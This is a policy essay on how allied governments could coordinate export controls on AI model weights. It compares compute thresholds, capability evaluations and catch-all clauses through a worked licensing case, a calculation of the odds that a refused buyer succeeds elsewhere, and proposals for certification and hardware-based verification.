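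The withdrawal also exposed a weakness of a list controlled by one state. BIS had created the favoured group in a single document, and it ended the group's privileges just as easily. A French cloud company that had paid for the required guards and windowless rooms would have had no say. Wassenaar's consensus rule makes it hard to add a control, but it also stops any single government from abolishing one for everyone.

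### Agreement, pressure and looser partnerships

Congress is now considering a more forceful way to align allied controls, the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to bring their rules on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If they did not, ASML would have to follow the American restrictions under threat of sanctions. Reiners said the bill would in effect stop the company from selling new machines to China, which provides about a fifth of its revenue, and from servicing those already delivered. He expected Congress to add the bill to the annual defence act, but noted that the White House could decide how strictly to apply it.

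At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported Dutch opposition to the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He also said European controls were effective and there was "no leakage". That last claim is hard to reconcile with the 270 infringements of dual-use rules that member states reported for 2024, though the total does not show whether any involved chipmaking equipment.

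The November threat by the Bureau of Industry and Security to penalise countries that tolerate evasion is similar pressure. Threats can work when the United States controls something the other country needs. They are less likely to produce careful enforcement, which depends on foreign officials being willing to investigate their own countries' companies.

Reiners identifies a deeper disagreement about aims. European governments have become more worried about Chinese industry, but they don't share Washington's interest in holding back China's AI sector, and European customers benefit when Chinese models compete with closed American ones. European governments also fear retaliation, because China's 2025 controls on rare earths hurt European companies as well as American ones. A shared control on models would be easier to justify to these governments if it targeted cyberattacks or biological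 weapons rather than Chinese competition.

The US State Department launched the Pax Silica partnership in December 2025. The governments that signed its founding declaration, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, agreed to cooperate on the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, and to protect sensitive technology. The declaration is not legally binding, and it contains no common control list and no duty to consult another member about a refused sale. Members could use the partnership to negotiate export rules, but the declaration does not set any.

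Gomes doubts that any one country's restrictions can contain open-weight models, and argues for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He wants it to work largely through safeguards built into chips. Hardware seems the easier starting point because a few governments could agree on rules for most of the largest machines. According to figures he cites, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 and China about 15 per cent. A small group of allies could also protect the weights of its own closed models, but could not prevent the release of comparable Chinese ones.

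## Capability tests and end-use tests compared as the basis of a shared AI regime

Allied governments that wanted to protect their developers' closed weights would each need a matching rule in national law. The rule could use a capability test, which depends on the model, or an end-use test, which depends on the customer. The capability test could be a compute threshold, as in ECCN 4E091, or an evaluation of what the finished model can do.

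### What the group would need

| Requirement | Compute threshold | Evaluation | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members can apply it alike | Yes, if they count operations the same way | Only under identical test conditions | No, officials judge buyers differently |
| The exporter can know the facts | Yes, before training | Yes, but only after training | Often not |
| Members can keep it up to date | With difficulty | With regular new tests | Its wording rarely needs changing |
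| It limits officials' discretion | Over which models need a licence | Over which models need a licence | Very little |
| It covers hosted access | Only if the law adds access to exports | Only if the law adds access to exports | Partly, through limits on services |
| Members can check what happens after transfer | No | No | No |

The weak point of a shared compute threshold is verification. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that governments with compute thresholds have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them. Allies could probably accept this, since a company that lies to its own government risks prosecution. It would be a much bigger problem in an agreement between rivals.

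An evaluation measures something closer to what governments worry about, but two laboratories can get different scores from the same model, for example if one lets it use more tokens. The group would therefore have to agree on the token limit, the tools, whether to switch off the safeguards, and the pass mark.

A catch-all clause requires exporters to judge their customers, which is harder when the model is hosted. Just Security describes American export rules as designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", whereas a hosted model keeps producing new answers for users who may be anonymous.

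Catch-all clauses seem easier to keep up to date, because "missile programme" means the same thing whatever the model, but enforcing them takes more and more work. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND, models buyers who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more of them want it, and a control can fail even if the policy hasn't changed. A capability test can fail this way when dangerous models are below its threshold, and a catch-all when there are more buyers and suppliers than officials can screen.

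A published capability test lets a developer tell whether it needs a licence, but officials still have discretion over whether to grant it. Under a catch-all, officials have discretion over both decisions. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed how far one government could stretch a clause about military intelligence. A shared regime could reduce this risk by requiring each member to give the others written reasons whenever it restricts a named model.

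The American catch-alls are better placed to cover hosted access because section 744.6 restricts services as well as exports. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that the clause applies whichever country an AI model comes from. The "support" it restricts includes "facilitating" a shipment. Other members could copy this clause without first settling whether an API request is an export.

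None of the three tests shows what a recipient does with the weights. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. Any shared regime would need conditions that still bind the recipient after the transfer.

### One request under three rules

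Suppose an engineering software company in State B asks a developer in State A to place a model's weights in a data centre in B so that it can fine-tune the model. The company's parent is in State C, where the company also serves a military university. A and B belong to the group, while C is outside it and under an arms embargo by the group's members.

**Under a capability test**, the developer needs a licence from A if the model is above the threshold. The test doesn't reveal the university, but it gives officials a reason to look for one. If the model is below the threshold, nobody has to check whether a university is involved. B needs the same rule in its own law, or the customer could lawfully send a copy of the weights from B to its parent.

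Under a catch-all, the developer has to look into the customer if there is a red flag, such as the university's name on the customer's client list. Suppose it learns that the university uses the customer's software both for teaching and in a weapons laboratory. Whether the developer now needs a licence depends on which jurisdiction's clause applies. The European clause covers military end uses in embargoed countries, but the weights are going to B, and a university that teaches with a model is not building it into military equipment. The American clause can apply because of who the user is, but if C is China, it covers only items on a special list unless BIS has informed the exporter otherwise. Developers in Berlin and Boston could therefore reach different answers on the same facts, and both might lawfully go ahead with the export.

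A test based on the parent company's headquarters would be simpler. American chip rules already work this way. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) mentions that the Commerce Department clarified in May 2026 how those rules apply to Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China. If the group adopted such a test for weights, the developer would need a licence as soon as it learned that the parent was headquartered in C, even if it never heard of the university.

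**Under a combination**, the procedure could be:

1. The developer checks the model against a published capability test. Below the threshold, only the ordinary catch-alls apply.
2. Above it, the developer asks who owns the customer, whom the customer serves and who will be able to copy the files. A parent outside the group means that the developer must apply for a licence.
3. A's officials consult B and decide by a fixed deadline. They could approve the transfer on condition that the weights stay in the data centre and that neither the parent nor the university gets access.
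4. B makes those conditions binding on the customer and the data centre operator. Adding a military client later requires B's permission.
5. If A refuses, it gives the other members the names of the customer and its parent, and they consult A before approving a similar request.

Pre-approval could make step 3 faster. The American programme for validated end users has pre-approved recipients since 2007 in return for end-use commitments and monitoring, as Gomes describes. A data centre in B could earn the same status.

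Small changes to the facts show what each rule contributes:

| Facts | Capability test alone | Catch-all alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above the threshold, university on the client list | Licence | Inquiry, then perhaps a licence | Licence |
| Model below the threshold, university on the client list | No licence | Inquiry, then perhaps a licence | Inquiry, then perhaps a licence |
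| Model above the threshold, customer hides the university | Licence, and officials may find the link | Probably no licence | Licence because of the parent, and officials may find the link |
| Model above the threshold, university signs up a year later | No new licence | No duty for the developer unless it was warned | B's permission |

The combination does at least as well as either test in each row, but some honest buyers would need a licence too, such as a hospital chain with a parent in C and no military clients. If A refuses the weights, the customer could still open an API account and pass the answers to the university. The group could apply the same conditions to large accounts, and the developer can close an account if the customer breaks the conditions.

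### Why refusals have to be shared

After A refuses, the customer can try another member with a comparable model. Suppose there are five such states, and each independently spots a bad buyer 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The buyer's chance of success is therefore:

**1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent**

Five fairly good screening systems together let through four times as many determined buyers as one of them would alone. This result depends on several assumptions:

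- Every state has a model that would satisfy the buyer, and one copy is enough.
- Every state that spots the buyer refuses, and none tells the others.
- The buyer can keep trying without being arrested or running out of time.
- The states' mistakes are independent of each other.

The last assumption is probably the least realistic. If all five states rely on the same databases and red flags, they will tend to reach the same decision about a front company. If their decisions always match, the buyer's chance stays at 10 per cent however many states it tries. But a 90 per cent detection rate may be too high an estimate for general-purpose software. If each state independently spots only 70 per cent of bad buyers, a buyer that tries all five succeeds 83 per cent of the time.

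Sharing refusals removes most of the benefit of trying again. If one refusal binds all five states, the buyer succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. But a buyer can change its name. If each of the other four states recognises a refused buyer half the time, and otherwise has a 90 per cent chance of refusing it anyway, the buyer's chance of success is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95^4, or about 27 per cent. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that buyers already use subsidiaries and intermediaries to get around restrictions, so members would need to share ownership details as well as names.

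States using a capability test also need to share licence refusals, because officials in each state can still be fooled. Catch-alls make this harder because many suspicious sales never reach an official. A company that sees a red flag may quietly drop the customer, which leaves no refusal to share. Is-informed letters are also secret. The group would have to collect reports of abandoned sales and circulate the letters among its members, which companies and intelligence agencies may resist.

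Binding refusals would also spread mistakes. If one state wrongly refused a hospital, the hospital could not get the model from any of the five. A duty to consult before approving, like the one in the nuclear and missile groups, is a reasonable compromise, particularly if the buyer can appeal.

### Certifying whole countries

The most detailed published plan is designed for a wider membership. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as existing bodies audit national regulators of aviation, shipping and banking. It would check whether a government has adopted agreed safety rules and can enforce them. Governments would inspect their own companies, although a small state could ask the organisation to do it.

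One proposed standard would require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, companies that train with large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

Trade restrictions would pressure states to join. Certified states would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting chips and models to those states. In the strongest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Enforcement would then happen by default, without governments having to agree on each punishment.

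The best objection is that the great powers have too little in common. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear powers all want to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, while the leading AI states want different things from regulation. Those states might also use inspections to learn each other's secrets, and if one large market left, others could follow. Trager and colleagues reply that national inspection keeps most secrets at home, and that a small club of aligned states could start sooner and share more, though outsiders would see it as less legitimate. That reply is good enough for export controls but less convincing for the import ban, because tracing every product designed with an uncertified model would be close to impossible now that people everywhere can download Chinese models.

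The paper cites civil aviation and anti-money-laundering standards as encouraging precedents. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, and the share of countries complying with international money-laundering standards rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. However, better aircraft explain some of the fall in accidents, and the paper concedes that the standards' effect on actual money laundering is hard to assess. It also argues that trade law would permit the restrictions, because governments are allowed to protect safety and essential security interests.

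The group would need an end-user rule as well as certification to handle the case of the military university. If B passed its audit, A's developer could treat B as a safe destination even though the customer's parent and client were in C.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something similar for hardware, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states without certified rules on frontier AI could not import advanced chips. Such a state could still download a model, but it would need chips to run many copies, so the agreement would limit the scale of use even where it could not keep the weights out.

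### Using evaluations as the threshold

A group could also require a licence for any closed model that passes an agreed test of dangerous ability. The test might measure how many recent software vulnerabilities from a secret set a model can fully exploit. In July 2026 such a test would have separated the best closed American models from Kimi K3.

Governments have barely started work on a common test. In August 2026 the security ministers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States discussed which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). They did not publish a list of characteristics or a test.

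The strongest objection to capability tests is that a poor score does not prove a model is safe. Testers may not know how to bring out an ability, and a developer that wants to avoid a licence has little reason to help them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of evaluations as early-stage and adds that a foreign government would also need proof that the tested model is the one the developer uses. One solution is to run the test inside a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, but current chips may not resist a determined state.

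Allies could avoid some of these difficulties by accepting each other's test results, much as they already rely on each other's licensing officials. A licensing test only has to pick out dangerous models better than an operation count does; it doesn't have to prove that a model is safe. The group could keep compute as a first filter for which models to test, while letting any member nominate a smaller model for testing.

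Evaluations also provide a way to decide when to end a control. The licence requirement could lapse once a published model passes the same test, so developers would not need licences for abilities that anyone can download. BIS had the same aim when it excluded models weaker than the best open ones, but it compared training compute instead of test results.

### The allied plans of 2025 and 2026

American plans have focused on persuading allies to join. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the State Department is to draw up the AI Action Plan's strategy for allies, which is also meant to stop them from supplying adversaries with technology the United States wants to control. Ten more countries signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In July a European delegation was in the United States to work out the scope of a technology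 dialogue, which was expected to include frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this as a move towards global licensing centred on Washington, in which other countries would need White House approval to train frontier models. Some allies have similar worries. A published test and a vote on changes would answer part of this criticism, but the United States would have to give up some of the freedom it used in June.

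Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends several layers of control, because buyers will get around any single one. These could include compute thresholds for training and formal control of access to running models. Developers cannot reliably identify foreign users, as the June shutdown showed. This is a strong argument against sorting all users by nationality, but a much weaker one against checking the few customers that buy very large volumes or want a version without the usual safeguards.

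American export controls burden some allied economies more than others, and Park argues that Washington must offset that burden if the allies are to keep cooperating. Compensating companies for lost sales would be expensive, and the amounts would be hard to calculate. But few allies have frontier AI developers that would lose sales under controls on model weights. The allies are mostly customers, so they may want guaranteed access more than any other offset.

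The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia cannot become self-sufficient in frontier AI and should use its bargaining power to secure access through permanent institutions. However, Washington could break a promise of access in a crisis. Storing a copy of the weights in Australia would make the promise more credible, but it would also create another place from which someone could steal them. A more modest agreement would state when Washington can stop access and how much notice it must give allies.

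Governments could also give different countries different versions of a model, as Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts the United States will do. This would let ordinary trade continue. Anthropic already sells one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. But an ally that gets the weaker version would have weaker tools for defending its networks, and may prefer a Chinese model that it can keep. Allies would accept tiers based on the customer's job, such as running a power grid, more readily than tiers based on nationality.

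### What hardware checks could add

In the worked case, A might approve the transfer if the customer promises to keep the weights in the data centre and to deny the university access to them. Checks built into chips and data centres could support the first promise but would do much less to support the second.

Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic. It was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations do not exist even as working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four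 years for enough chips to have the feature.

Gomes argues that getting countries and companies to adopt hardware governance is a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility. That is plausible for simple checks such as verifying a chip's location, but Ansari's evidence suggests otherwise for the checks a treaty would need most. Even a location check can fail if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. A friendly government in B could allow this much more easily than a rival.

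Another fairly simple measure is a cap on outgoing data. The group could adopt the rate from the January 2025 rule's six-month extraction test, which is about 63 kilobytes a second for a one-terabyte model. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, about 315 simultaneous users would reach that cap. A hospital or an engineering company could work within it. A service with 10,000 simultaneous users would send about two megabytes a second, enough to send out the whole model in six days if a thief could disguise it as ordinary answers.

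An operator cannot learn from a chip why somebody is asking a question. The university's missile designers and its first-year students might use the same model, on the same machine, for similar calculations. Logs of their questions would help, but only if the developer or operator reads them, and customers with medical records or trade secrets will resist that. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims, and an employee of the customer may well know about the university's account long before a sensor could detect anything unusual.
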